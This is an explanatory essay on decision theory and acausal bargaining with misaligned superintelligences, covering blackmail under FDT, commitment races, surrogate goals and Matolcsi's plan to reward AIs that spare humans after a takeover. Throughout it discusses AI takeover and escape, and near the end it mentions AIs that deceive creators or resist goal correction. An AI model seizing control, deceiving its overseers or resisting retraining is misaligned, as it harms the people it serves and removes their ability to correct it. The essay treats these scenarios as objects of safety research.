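An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) can understand a threat and still refuse it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) illustrates this with a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that would publish the information, costing each of them $1 million. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. The blackmailer predicts perfectly how the victim would respond, and runs the program only if she expects to be paid.

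Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory pay, because the program is already running and paying $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer foresees this and targets them. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter, because she reasons that the blackmailer's prediction depends on the procedure she is using to decide. If that procedure leads to refusal, the blackmailer would not have run the program. The same reasoning counts against Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it.

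However, FDT doesn't recommend refusing every threat. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000, so the agent refuses. If the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, the agent pays.

This limit of 0.1 per cent is the demand divided by the damage. In the threat game, the limit is one in eight. If the punisher asks for only one star and threatens to take everything, then with the share of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ used earlier, refusing is better only if fewer than about one punisher in 5 × 10¹⁹ would attack regardless. The case for refusing is therefore weakest for the smallest demands. But a machine known to grant small demands might face many of them, and a thousand demands for 0.1 per cent each would take everything it had, so it has to count all the threats that its policy would attract.

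### Punishers that would act anyway

Defenders of the deterrent can reply that not every conditional penalty is blackmail. A blackmailer makes a threat only because she expects to profit from it. A punisher that would fight betrayers even if the threat never deterred any machine is more like a cliff. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) would walk around a cliff, because refusing to do so wouldn't remove the danger.

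Anyone who commits to punishing because it might work can't give this reply. Their decision depends on whether machines give in, so machines have a reason not to give in. The earlier calculation for a civilisation that doesn't yet know its fate has this weakness, since it recommends committing only if the commitment saves enough creators. A species that hates the murder of creators for its own sake, and would avenge it whatever the consequences, is a more convincing punisher than one that commits because of a calculation.

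If machines gave in to every punisher that seemed unconditional, calculating civilisations would gain by imitating vengeful ones. The imitators could make themselves unable to reconsider and erase the evidence of why they did it. A cautious machine might therefore refuse even a punisher that seemed sincere, to avoid encouraging imitators. Whether it should depends on how common sincere punishers are and how well it can distinguish them from imitators, and nobody has data on either.

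### Threat or enforcement

People who think one should resist blackmail usually also accept that a court may fine a thief. To decide whether a punisher is more like the blackmailer or the court, one has to say what would have happened otherwise, and accounts differ on this baseline.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as a demand backed by a harmful act that the sender would otherwise have no interest in carrying out. The baseline is what the sender would do if it couldn't influence the target. By this definition, the punisher in the game is making a threat, because it would otherwise prefer 0 to −5. But a state that imprisons burglars only to deter burglary is also making one, so the definition doesn't separate unfair threats from fair ones.

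A fair-shares test would treat a demand as bullying only if it exceeded what a reasonable bargain would give. This requires a formula for dividing the gains and an agreed baseline for what happens if there is no bargain. If the baseline is the machine's undisturbed rule over its planet, the punisher is extracting any concession made to the creators, but if it is the situation before the takeover, the machine is taking something.

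Critch's norm of respecting boundaries suggests a third baseline, which is who was entitled to what before anyone interfered. Under that baseline, punishing the machine counts as enforcement, because its creators controlled their own bodies and planet before it interfered.

In *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, MSRayne treats aligned civilisations that don't join as free-riders. The baseline is then a world in which nobody makes the promise. The argument works less well against misaligned machines. In the threat game, a machine gets 10 without the promise and at most 9 with it, so it is hard to call the machine a free-rider.

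| Test | Baseline | Punishing a machine that killed its creators is |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's interests | What the punisher would do if it couldn't influence the machine | A threat |
| Fair shares | The outcome without a bargain, and a formula for dividing gains | Either, depending on that outcome |
| Boundaries | Who was entitled to what before the takeover | Enforcement |
| Free-riding | A world in which nobody makes the promise | A threat, since the machine gains nothing from the promise |

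*Functional Decision Theory* also defines fairness, but as a property of the problems used to test decision theories, not as justice between agents. It calls a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, not on how it reaches its decision. A rule against killing one's creators meets this standard. MSRayne's rule meets it only partly, because it sorts machines by their values, although a machine that can rewrite its goals has some control over those too.

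None of these baselines is neutral. A paperclip maximiser has strong reason to prefer a baseline on which its creators never had a claim to anything, and an aligned superintelligence has equally strong reason to prefer the opposite.

### Commitment races

If the sides disagree about the baseline, each may try to bind itself to its own version before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can happen between "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, even unfair ones.

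The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must now swerve or crash. If both do it at the same moment, they crash.

Superintelligences that exchange no signals cannot see who committed first, as drivers in a game of chicken can. In *The Commitment Races problem*, being first depends on what each agent has learned about the others, not on clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the others, partly by thinking about them, and at every point it yields to the commitments it has already discovered. A punisher built in year 100 million can therefore be first relative to a machine that seizes its planet in year 0, if the machine works out what the punisher will do before settling its own policy. The machine is first if it commits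 to refusing threats before it thinks about punishers at all, and the punisher's creators later deduce this.

Each agent thus has a reason to commit before it thinks too much about the others, though collectively they would do better to learn more and commit later. Kokotajlo adds that adopting an updateless decision theory is like making a large number of commitments at once. A real agent cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think before making those commitments. An updateless punisher faces this problem too, and its policy may reflect mistakes it made when it knew very little.

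In his example of the danger, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and severely punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of both sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later, the AIs meet and go to war.

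Even a small difference between the two standards can lead to war. Suppose an aligned superintelligence and a paperclip maximiser are dividing a region that a war would make worthless to both. The aligned one values its share by the square root of its size, and the paperclip maximiser values its own share in proportion to its size. The aligned one should get 33 per cent under the Nash solution and 38 per cent under the other. If it insists on 38 per cent and the paperclip maximiser has committed to punishing any demand above 33, they fight and lose the whole region over a disagreement about a twentieth of it.

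Kokotajlo responds to the objection that human societies contain few devastating threats and even fewer damaging fights. He argues that an AI can make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may not expect a population of rivals to exploit it if it gives in. He thinks the creators of a well-aligned AI would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser if their AI ended up at war with many other value systems, but he isn't certain that the problem is big.

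One proposed remedy is a mandatory delay before a commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the others have done. This might help AI developers on the same planet, but civilisations that have never exchanged a message have no way to implement it.

### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to limit the harm from threats that are carried out. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Bob, who lets an AI make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could tell his AI to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

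The AI's concern about burnt money is a surrogate goal. Unlike a commitment never to give in, it doesn't harm Alice, and Bob can adopt it without working out how strong her position is. But it works only if she believes that the AI cares about the money. She is indifferent between the two threats, so she may still choose the advertisements. Bob could discourage this by making his AI slightly less willing to give in to that threat, though this could harm him if she failed to notice the surrogate goal.

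Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 invented scenarios to test whether language models could follow such a goal by responding to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. Telling a model about the goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it to respond this way. Another successful method used three prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat and ask for a response. This method had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is very old by 2026 standards.

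An aligned superintelligence could use a surrogate goal to protect its creators from extortion. If it cared as much about preventing a harmless arrangement of metal spheres as about saving its creators' lives, an enemy could threaten to build the spheres instead. The enemy would be just as likely to get what it wanted, but nobody would be hurt if the threat failed and the enemy carried it out. A surrogate goal would be less attractive to a punisher trying to discipline machines, because a punisher that wants justice for the dead may not accept a harmless penalty.

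### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, players have representatives play a game for them, and can jointly instruct the representatives to consider only some strategies and to value outcomes differently. These instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as in the original game, however that game would have gone.

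Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, analyze a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. She would never concede unprompted, because swerving is always better for her. The players agree to first play a substitute game in which their choices have no direct effect, and then act according to its result.

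| Choices in the substitute game | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They randomise between both daring and both swerving |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 4 |

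Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choices compare as they did before. The players should therefore choose in the substitute game as they would have in the original. Whatever they choose, neither does worse than in the original game, and a clash is much less damaging.

The method can't improve the threat game described earlier, even if the sides can also destroy resources or pay each other. In the outcomes that pay 10 and 0 or 9 and 1, neither side can gain without the other losing, so the new payoffs must keep the machine's 10 at 10 and its 9 at 9. The only rule of the form "multiply by one number and add another" that does this leaves all its payoffs unchanged, including the 2 it gets when punished. The same is true of the punisher's payoffs. Improvement would require something from outside the game, such as a harmless form of punishment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show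 that contracts with an outside party make improvements possible in nearly every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total, but two superintelligences would first have to find an outsider they both trusted.

The agreement also has to come before the conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that act through programs able to respond to each other's code. In its method of "renegotiation", each program keeps its default strategy, but if the defaults would clash and both programs support renegotiation, they replace the result with one that is better for both. Civilisations that have never communicated might each add such a clause, but the clauses would have to be compatible and the programs would have to be genuine.

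*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable code can also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, including disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Two civilisations at a border might find it easier to check a promise never to use a particular weapon than to check a hidden bargaining program.

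### Counter-threats

A misaligned machine that expects punishers could go beyond refusing and promise to make any war as destructive as possible. If this changed the punisher's payoff from −5 to −20, committing to punish would be worthwhile only if fewer than one machine in 21 refused regardless, rather than fewer than one in six. The machine's own payoff from a war might also fall below 2, but it would avoid that loss if the punisher backed down.

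The machine might also spare its creators, as the rule demands, but hold them hostage and later threaten to torture them unless the punisher gave up territory. A punisher that cares about creators is an obvious target. A commenter on MSRayne's proposal considered a similar case, in which an alien paperclip maximiser threatens to torture humans unless humanity makes paperclips. The commenter thought the best response under FDT was to ignore blackmail or to defect against anyone who attempts it. But if that policy is right for humans, a paperclip maximiser can adopt it too and ignore MSRayne's threat.

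The same commenter called the proposal a hawk strategy, meaning one that succeeds only if the other side backs down. Humanity would be announcing its hostility to alien paperclip maximisers while still small and weak. MSRayne conceded that such a maximiser might already be expanding towards Earth, in which case the message would rule out a compromise and lead to humanity's annihilation.

Under the cube rule, a civilisation that has been expanding for a million years has about one chance in a million against a machine that has been expanding for 100 million. It would have good reason to negotiate, but its promise would oblige it to fight. The machine might also respond to the message by attacking at once, before the new civilisation could grow. A broadcast is therefore most dangerous when it reaches someone older, and critics of the 2025 broadcast proposal pointed out that old civilisations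 are also the most likely to be listening.

### Creating what others disvalue

MSRayne's promise allows agents to produce what an opponent disvalues, and another commenter objected to this on moral grounds. The commenter wrote that nobody should want a universe in which agents spend resources for that purpose, and called it the worst thing anyone could do, worse than competing for resources or even eating one another.

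If the opponent disvalues anti-paperclips, producing them wastes matter but needn't hurt anyone. The objection is much more serious if the opponent disvalues suffering. The second clause of the promise targets aligned superintelligences whose creators declined to join, and many of these would presumably care about their creators' pain. Taken literally, the promise would let humanity's side punish them by creating beings that suffer. MSRayne's suggestion of going easier on them doesn't rule this out.

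Permitting threats to create disvalue would also make superintelligences with humane values the easiest to extort. A paperclip maximiser has nothing worse than defeat to fear, while civilisations that care about suffering can be threatened with outcomes far worse than losing everything they own.

A punisher that takes resources from a betrayer can use them, and nobody has to create suffering for its own sake, although a war may still cause a great deal of it. Refusing to trade is milder, and leaves the machine no worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose that trade is worth 2 to each side and that the punisher offers it only to machines that comply. A compliant machine gets 9 + 2 = 11, which is more than the 10 it gets by not complying. The punisher loses 2 by refusing to trade with a betrayer, compared with 5 by punishing it. It still has to commit to refusing, because it would rather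 trade with everyone. The refusal deters only if the trade is worth more to the machine than the 1 it gives up by complying.

The commenter also rejected MSRayne's aim of minimising the space that misaligned superintelligences control, arguing that humanity should instead try to promote its own values. A plan that made both aligned and misaligned superintelligences more likely, by reducing the risk that civilisations destroy themselves in a nuclear war, could benefit both kinds. Humanity would then have no reason in principle to prefer biological civilisations to misaligned AIs as trading partners, apart from any values they happened to share with humanity. Like other critics of acausal trade, the commenter doubted that anyone could model distant minds well enough for it to work.

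MSRayne accepted most of the criticism, withdrew the proposal, and resolved to stop thinking about acausal matters. MSRayne admitted writing the post to convince readers instead of looking for reasons the idea might be wrong, and would probably not have published it after a serious attempt to refute it, by MSRayne's own account. In the same discussion, MSRayne asked whether anything like the idea could be saved, and still thought it harmless to send other civilisations what humans know about alignment, without the threat.

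## Offering a reward instead of a punishment

An aligned superintelligence could reward machines that spare their creators instead of fighting those that don't. In the threat game, a machine that complied got 9 instead of 10, so a reward of more than 1 would leave it better off than if nobody had interfered. With those payoffs no deal is possible, because the aligned superintelligence gains only 1 from compliance. If it valued the creators' lives at 5, it could give the machine 3 and still gain 2. A reward works only if the aligned superintelligence values the creators' lives more than the machine values the resources they use.

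### Nelson's simulated rogues

Rolf Nelson's 2007 scheme, posted to the AI mailing list SL4, began as a threat. It concerns a rogue AI that wants to finish a long calculation and would be slightly more certain of finishing if it turned the Earth into computer hardware. Nelson suggested that humanity promise in advance that any friendly AI it later built would simulate many such rogues. The friendly AI would let a simulated rogue finish its calculation if it left its simulated Earth alone, and would switch it off otherwise. A real rogue AI that couldn't rule out being simulated would then have a reason to leave the real Earth alone. As calculated earlier, even a small chance of being simulated can be enough.

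Other participants in the discussion recast the scheme as cooperation. Friendly and rogue AIs simulate each other. In the worlds they control, the friendly AIs carry out the rogues' calculations, and the rogues spare the Earth in theirs, without either side having to promise first.

Both versions work only if a simulation can satisfy the AI's goal. The digits of pi are the same in a simulation, but a paperclip maximiser may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips.

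### Dr Evil and his copy

Nelson's rogue AI also has to take seriously that it might be a copy. Adam Elga defended this kind of reasoning in "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" (2004). Dr Evil sits in a fortress that nobody can attack and is about to destroy the Earth when a message arrives. Its senders have made an exact copy of him, in a copy of his fortress, and the copy is reading the same message. They will torture the copy if he tries to destroy the Earth and treat him well if he surrenders.

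Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is equally likely to be the copy or the original. He supports this with a case in which researchers toss a coin while a man called Al sleeps. The coin has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate Al whatever the result. In the first version, both men wake up. In the second, only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Whoever wakes in the second version has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent.

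Now suppose that both men wake, and one of them learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. He knows just what the lone waker knows, so he too should give heads 10 per cent. If a was his probability of being Al before he learned this, then

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is a = 1/2.

Dr Evil therefore faces an even chance of torture and should surrender, unless he cares more about destroying the Earth than about avoiding that risk. Nelson notes in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion, and guesses that Elga, if asked, would admit that he himself wouldn't surrender.

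Dr Evil surrenders because he cares what happens to him, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't care what happens to itself. Believing that it might be a copy should therefore change what it does only if a copy's actions affect the number of real paperclips.

### Matolcsi's proposal

David Matolcsi meets this condition by paying simulated AIs outside the simulation. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), he describes what humanity should do if it succeeds in aligning a superintelligence and goes on to settle a large part of the universe:

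1. It simulates many societies that are about to build an AI capable of taking over their world. The simulations have to convince an AI that has only just become this capable and has not yet built far more intelligent successors. If computers can't manage this, humanity can use real planets under a fake sky.
2. Where a misaligned AI takes over, humanity watches what it does. The approved behaviour is to prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, but otherwise to leave the humans unharmed. The AI must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
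3. If the AI does this, humanity's superintelligence checks that the commitment will hold, reveals itself and gives the AI ten planets in the real universe.
4. If the AI harms the humans, or starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself, humanity stops it. The best it can then expect is a server to run on.

The timing in the second step matters because the AI's uncertainty won't last. As it spreads through space, it becomes less plausible that anyone would simulate so large a world, and the AI grows more confident that it is in base reality, not a simulation. An AI that waited until it was sure would have no reason left to spare anyone. The rule therefore requires the AI to make the commitment before building much smarter successors or beginning large-scale colonisation. After that, it can conquer the rest of the universe, and discovering that it is in base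 reality no longer endangers the people on Earth.

Matolcsi also varies the reward with how the AI treats humans. An AI would lose part of its ten planets in proportion to the number of people it killed during the takeover. It would get two planets if it permanently left only some humans alive and free, and up to ten extra for improving life on Earth in ways that people there accepted.

Despite the post's title, Matolcsi says the plan involves no clever trick, because people in worlds where alignment succeeds really do give up resources for people in worlds where it fails.

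### The price

Let p be the AI's chance of being in one of these simulations. If it spares the humans, it gains ten planets with probability p and gives up one with probability 1 − p. Sparing them is worthwhile if 10p > 1 − p, so p must exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the AI sees only a 50 per cent chance that the simulators will deliver the reward, the threshold rises to 1/6.

Humanity could raise p by running more simulations, but each one adds up to ten planets to the bill. Suppose that alignment succeeds in a share a of worlds, that each of these runs N simulations, and that an AI takes over in every other world. If the AI weighs each situation by how often it occurs, sparing the humans pays when

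a × 10N > 1 − a.

The number of simulations appears only in 10N, the total number of planets each successful world gives away. One simulation with a prize of a million planets is as persuasive as 100,000 simulations with prizes of ten planets each.

Nate Soares made this point in the comments on Matolcsi's post, arguing that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi agreed for AIs that maximise expected value. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may reason less consistently, and a high chance of being in a simulation might sway it more than a small chance of a huge reward.

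The table shows how much each successful world must give in total to make giving up one planet worthwhile for an AI. It assumes 10²¹ stars within reach, about the number used earlier for ships travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, with one usable planet each.

| Share of worlds where alignment succeeds | Planets each must pay | Share of its resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 10²¹ |
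| 1 in 100 | 99 | About 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 1 in a million | About a million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 1 in a trillion | About a trillion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² | Almost 40 times all it has |

Sparing the Earth could delay the AI's first ships, and the AI may lose more from that delay than from giving up the planet. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, about one part in five billion of the total. Allowing for aliens who might take territory in the meantime, Matolcsi estimates that the AI loses at most one part in 100 million per year of delay. He suggests offering it one part in ten million. If each successful world gives that amount once, the offer is good enough when alignment succeeds in more than one world in eleven. If alignment succeeds in one world in a thousand, the offer has to rise to about one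 part in 100,000.

None of this would prevent violence during the takeover. For an AI racing against humans or other AIs, winning quickly might be worth far more than the planets it would lose for killing people. Matolcsi accepts that it might use weapons of mass destruction.

An AI that cares only about its own survival might concede much more. Matolcsi proposes guaranteeing such an AI's survival if it hands power to a successor aligned with humans, giving it a 50 per cent chance if it leaves them alone, and at most a 25 per cent chance if it harms them needlessly. Suppose that handing over power in base reality would lower its chance of survival by one percentage point. In a simulation, handing over power instead of leaving humans alone would raise that chance by 50 points, so the handover is worthwhile once p, the probability that the AI is in a simulation, exceeds about 2 per cent. Commenters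 replied that other simulators would make competing offers to an AI so easily swayed, and Matolcsi came to think this part of the plan less likely to work.

After conquering the universe, the misaligned AI could also simulate young AIs and reward those that ignored the humans. Nelson raised a similar possibility in 2007, when he listed an AI that creates many simulated copies of itself among the ways his scheme could fail. Matolcsi answers that the AI would have to outbid humanity in planets as well as in simulations. An AI that values all planets equally gains nothing by giving up ten to save one, whereas many humans would gladly give up ten to save the Earth.

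### Whether the payers exist

In a 2022 essay, Soares argued against hoping that decision theory would make a misaligned AI generous. In his view, for example, an AI won't give up half the universe for a reward smaller than half. Matolcsi agrees, so he asks the AI for little and offers it more in return. Soares's later comments address the proposal more directly.

They rely on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each possible outcome of a quantum event happens in a separate branch of reality. Someone who gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of success may just be unsure how hard alignment is. If it is far too hard for present-day humanity, almost every branch that splits off from now on will fail. Suppose success would require 75 even-odds quantum events to all turn out in humanity's favour. The successful branches would then have a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, about 3 in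 10²³, and everything they own would hardly buy a single star for the failed branches. Soares gave this number as the point at which trade breaks down, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

Matolcsi replied that the civilisations offering the reward needn't have branched off recently. A human civilisation that took a different course 200 years ago could also offer it, as long as it was similar enough to make the same kind of promise. Soares answered that civilisations that diverged earlier would have many more failed civilisations to rescue. Matolcsi thought only the ratio of successes to failures mattered, since there would also be more successful civilisations to share the work.

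The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that chance could affect the outcome so little. If Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by only one part in ten billion, and one quantum event before his birth decided whether he or a sibling was born, then that event changed humanity's chances by vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares accepted that 75 well-chosen events 50 years ago could very likely have changed the outcome, but he was much less sure about events in the last few years.

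This reply helps only when the successful branches own enough to compensate the AIs. If one branch in ten billion succeeds, it can easily give up ten billion planets to save one. But even on Ord's lower figure, compensating the AIs for a year's delay would take twice what the successful branches own.

### What to pay in

Different misaligned AIs will want different things. In Soares's example, humanity survives in 1 per cent of branches, an AI makes paperclips in another 1 per cent, an AI makes giant gold obelisks in another, and so on. The survivors don't know which AI killed their relatives in the other branches.

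The survivors can choose one of the 99 goals at random and give planets to an AI that has it. If each surviving branch gives R planets, the paperclip maximiser expects R/99 planets from each. There is one surviving branch for every branch in which the maximiser gives up a planet, so it gains if R is above 99, the same number as in the table. The variety of goals therefore doesn't increase the number of planets the survivors need to give, provided that they choose among the goals in the right proportions.

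Soares doubted that they could, because they would mostly imagine plausible AIs that had never existed in any branch. If only one reward in 2⁵⁰ went to a goal that some real AI had, he argued, the deal would fail. Matolcsi eventually offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide, and Soares changed his mind while the two worked out the terms in private. He conceded that an AI should accept the trade if it can't tell whether it arose in a simulation and if AIs inside and outside simulations don't differ predictably in their goals.

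Matolcsi's plan still needs simulations good enough to keep the AI uncertain whether it is in one, and the AI's reasoning must be open to that possibility. Nelson's list of failures includes creators who are sure their world is real and program the AI to believe the same, and an AI that destroys the world before it considers the question.

### Whether they would pay

Successful humans might prefer to use the planets for something else. Soares guessed that one large universe full of people enjoying themselves is worth more than two universes half as large. Another commenter suggested that anyone who wanted more worlds with a living humanity could recreate the Earth in a universe they already controlled, without giving planets to a distant AI.

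Matolcsi answered that most people don't think this way when their friends and children are at risk, and that not everyone has to take part. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own the one part in 100 million needed to offset a year's delay.

Matolcsi also wanted to bind his future self, because a million years after a successful outcome he might no longer feel the fear that made the trade attractive. One commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought that a rich adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on comics. The commenter replied that future people who value every extra planet as much as the last would consider even that fraction a large sacrifice. After others warned against rash commitments to acausal trade, Matolcsi reduced his promise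 to supporting the plan and helping to fund it if no serious objection emerged.

The payer has the same problem as the aligned superintelligence that finds a betrayer. Its own creators have survived, so it no longer needs the bargain.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt proposed that civilisations treat the payments as insurance premiums. He imagined three planets, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI. Their inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare their creators, but only if those creators would have done the same. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, so each planet's risk of extinction falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent.

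This result depends on the failures being independent. If there is an 80 per cent chance that all three planets share a fate and a 20 per cent chance that their fates are independent, the risk falls only to 42.5 per cent. Soares expected strong correlation, because nearly every civilisation at humanity's level may fail to solve alignment. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one civilisation in a thousand would remain in control. If each of those gave a thousandth of its resources, each failed civilisation would have about a millionth of a civilisation's resources to bargain with, which is a hundred times Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay.

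Soares also doubted that competent civilisations would join an insurance pool with incompetent ones, which he compared to a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. Greenblatt replied that people would want to sign up at age ten, before they knew who would smoke. As with the commitment to punish, civilisations that aren't updateless would have to commit before they learned whether they were competent.

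A civilisation confident of success has little reason to insure against failure by promising a reward, just as it has little reason to commit to punishment. But for one that fears extinction, giving up a thousandth of its resources is a modest sacrifice, whereas a civilisation that commits to punishment might lose everything in a war.

### Trade at an actual meeting

Soares thought that if the two sides could meet, nobody would need to build a simulation or reason about other branches. Humans who reached another civilisation's misaligned AI could ask whether it had kept a copy of its creators and offer a star in return. An AI that foresaw such offers would have a reason to keep a copy. Unlike a punisher, the humans would also have a reason to follow through when the time came, because they would receive people they cared about.

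However, the AI might kill its creators and keep only scans of their brains. To prevent this, buyers would have to offer more for living creators. If the AI has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a buyer, and sparing the creators delays its expansion by a year, losing it 2 × 10¹¹ stars, the extra reward has to exceed 2 × 10¹² stars. This is still only two billionths of the 10²¹ stars assumed above. Soares was less worried about the size of the reward than about the buyers, since aliens might buy human minds for purposes that humans would find strange or horrible.

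Two superintelligences that meet can also make a values handshake, an agreement to pursue a weighted mixture of both their goals, with weights that reflect their strength. Suppose one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of their combined resources. If they fight, the stronger side can expect to end up with 72 per cent of the original resources and the weaker side with 8 per cent. If they avoid war and split the saved fifth equally, they get 82 and 18 per cent. They may do better still if one object can serve both goals, such as a paperclip that is also a corkscrew. As with partial alignment, they need to agree on shares of resources and not just on weights.

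A paperclip maximiser can make such an agreement as well as any biological civilisation's superintelligence can. This supports the view of MSRayne's critic that misaligned AIs are in principle no worse trading partners than aliens. A paperclip maximiser may even be easier to deal with than an aligned superintelligence whose creators enjoy cruelty.

But if aligned superintelligences offered everyone the same terms, machines would gain nothing by sparing their creators. In the example, the stronger side could give 18 per cent to a machine whose creators were alive and just over 8 per cent to one that had killed them. Both machines would prefer their share to war, and the difference would be a large reward for sparing their creators. The stronger side would have to commit to this policy beforehand, because at the meeting it would rather drive a hard bargain with both.

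### Bostrom's "Hail Mary"

Nick Bostrom's 2014 paper "Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification" proposes a different approach with the same aim. Builders who don't know how to specify human values could try to give their AI the goal of doing what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want it to do. The approach is named after a desperate long pass in American football.

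Such an AI needs no reward, because it already wants to please other superintelligences. If enough of them are aligned with civilisations that care about strangers, they will presumably want it to spare its creators. If most are misaligned, it may fill the universe with whatever they like best. The plan also requires builders who can give their AI the goal of pleasing other superintelligences but can't give it the goal of promoting human welfare. Nelson, Matolcsi and MSRayne instead all try to influence an AI whose builders have no control over its goals.

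### Rewards compared with punishments

A threat never has to be carried out if it always works, whereas a reward has to be given every time it works. Rewards can still take far fewer resources overall, because giving away a few planets uses much less than fighting a war. Suppose that punishing one betrayer uses 1 per cent of an aligned superintelligence's resources and that each reward uses one part in ten million. Punishment then takes fewer resources only if fewer than about one machine in 100,000 betrays its creators.

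A machine also has less reason to refuse a reward than to resist a threat. Fewer agents will threaten a machine that is known to resist threats, but being known to turn down gifts only loses it the gifts. However, Nelson's list includes an AI with a basic goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, which would refuse to be swayed by either rewards or punishments.

Simulations blur the distinction between a reward and a threat for some AIs. If an AI cares about the experiences of all its copies, and humanity creates many copies that will fare badly unless they cooperate, Soares regards this as a threat that a sensible AI would ignore. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it existed, even one that refuses to cooperate, because the AI may be able to suffer and because its creators should not threaten it. A simulation is hard to describe as a threat if the AI would prefer it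 to no simulation, but that comparison doesn't suit Nelson's original scheme, in which the friendly AI switches off the rogues that disobey.

Rewards raise their own moral problems. A realistic simulation of a takeover may contain people who suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or characters without consciousness. If that proved impossible, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them grateful for having lived. Some AIs would also want to do terrible things with their ten planets. He would offer an AI that loved fox-hunting 30 planets stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing. He expects no acceptable deal to be possible with others.

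Rewarding a machine that has seized a planet could also encourage takeovers. An AI that would otherwise have let its creators correct its goals might rebel because it expected a reward for showing mercy afterwards. Matolcsi adds a rule for AIs that could deceive their creators but choose to let training align them. Humanity would save a copy of such an AI from before its goals changed, revive it outside the simulation and reward it at least as much as one that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.
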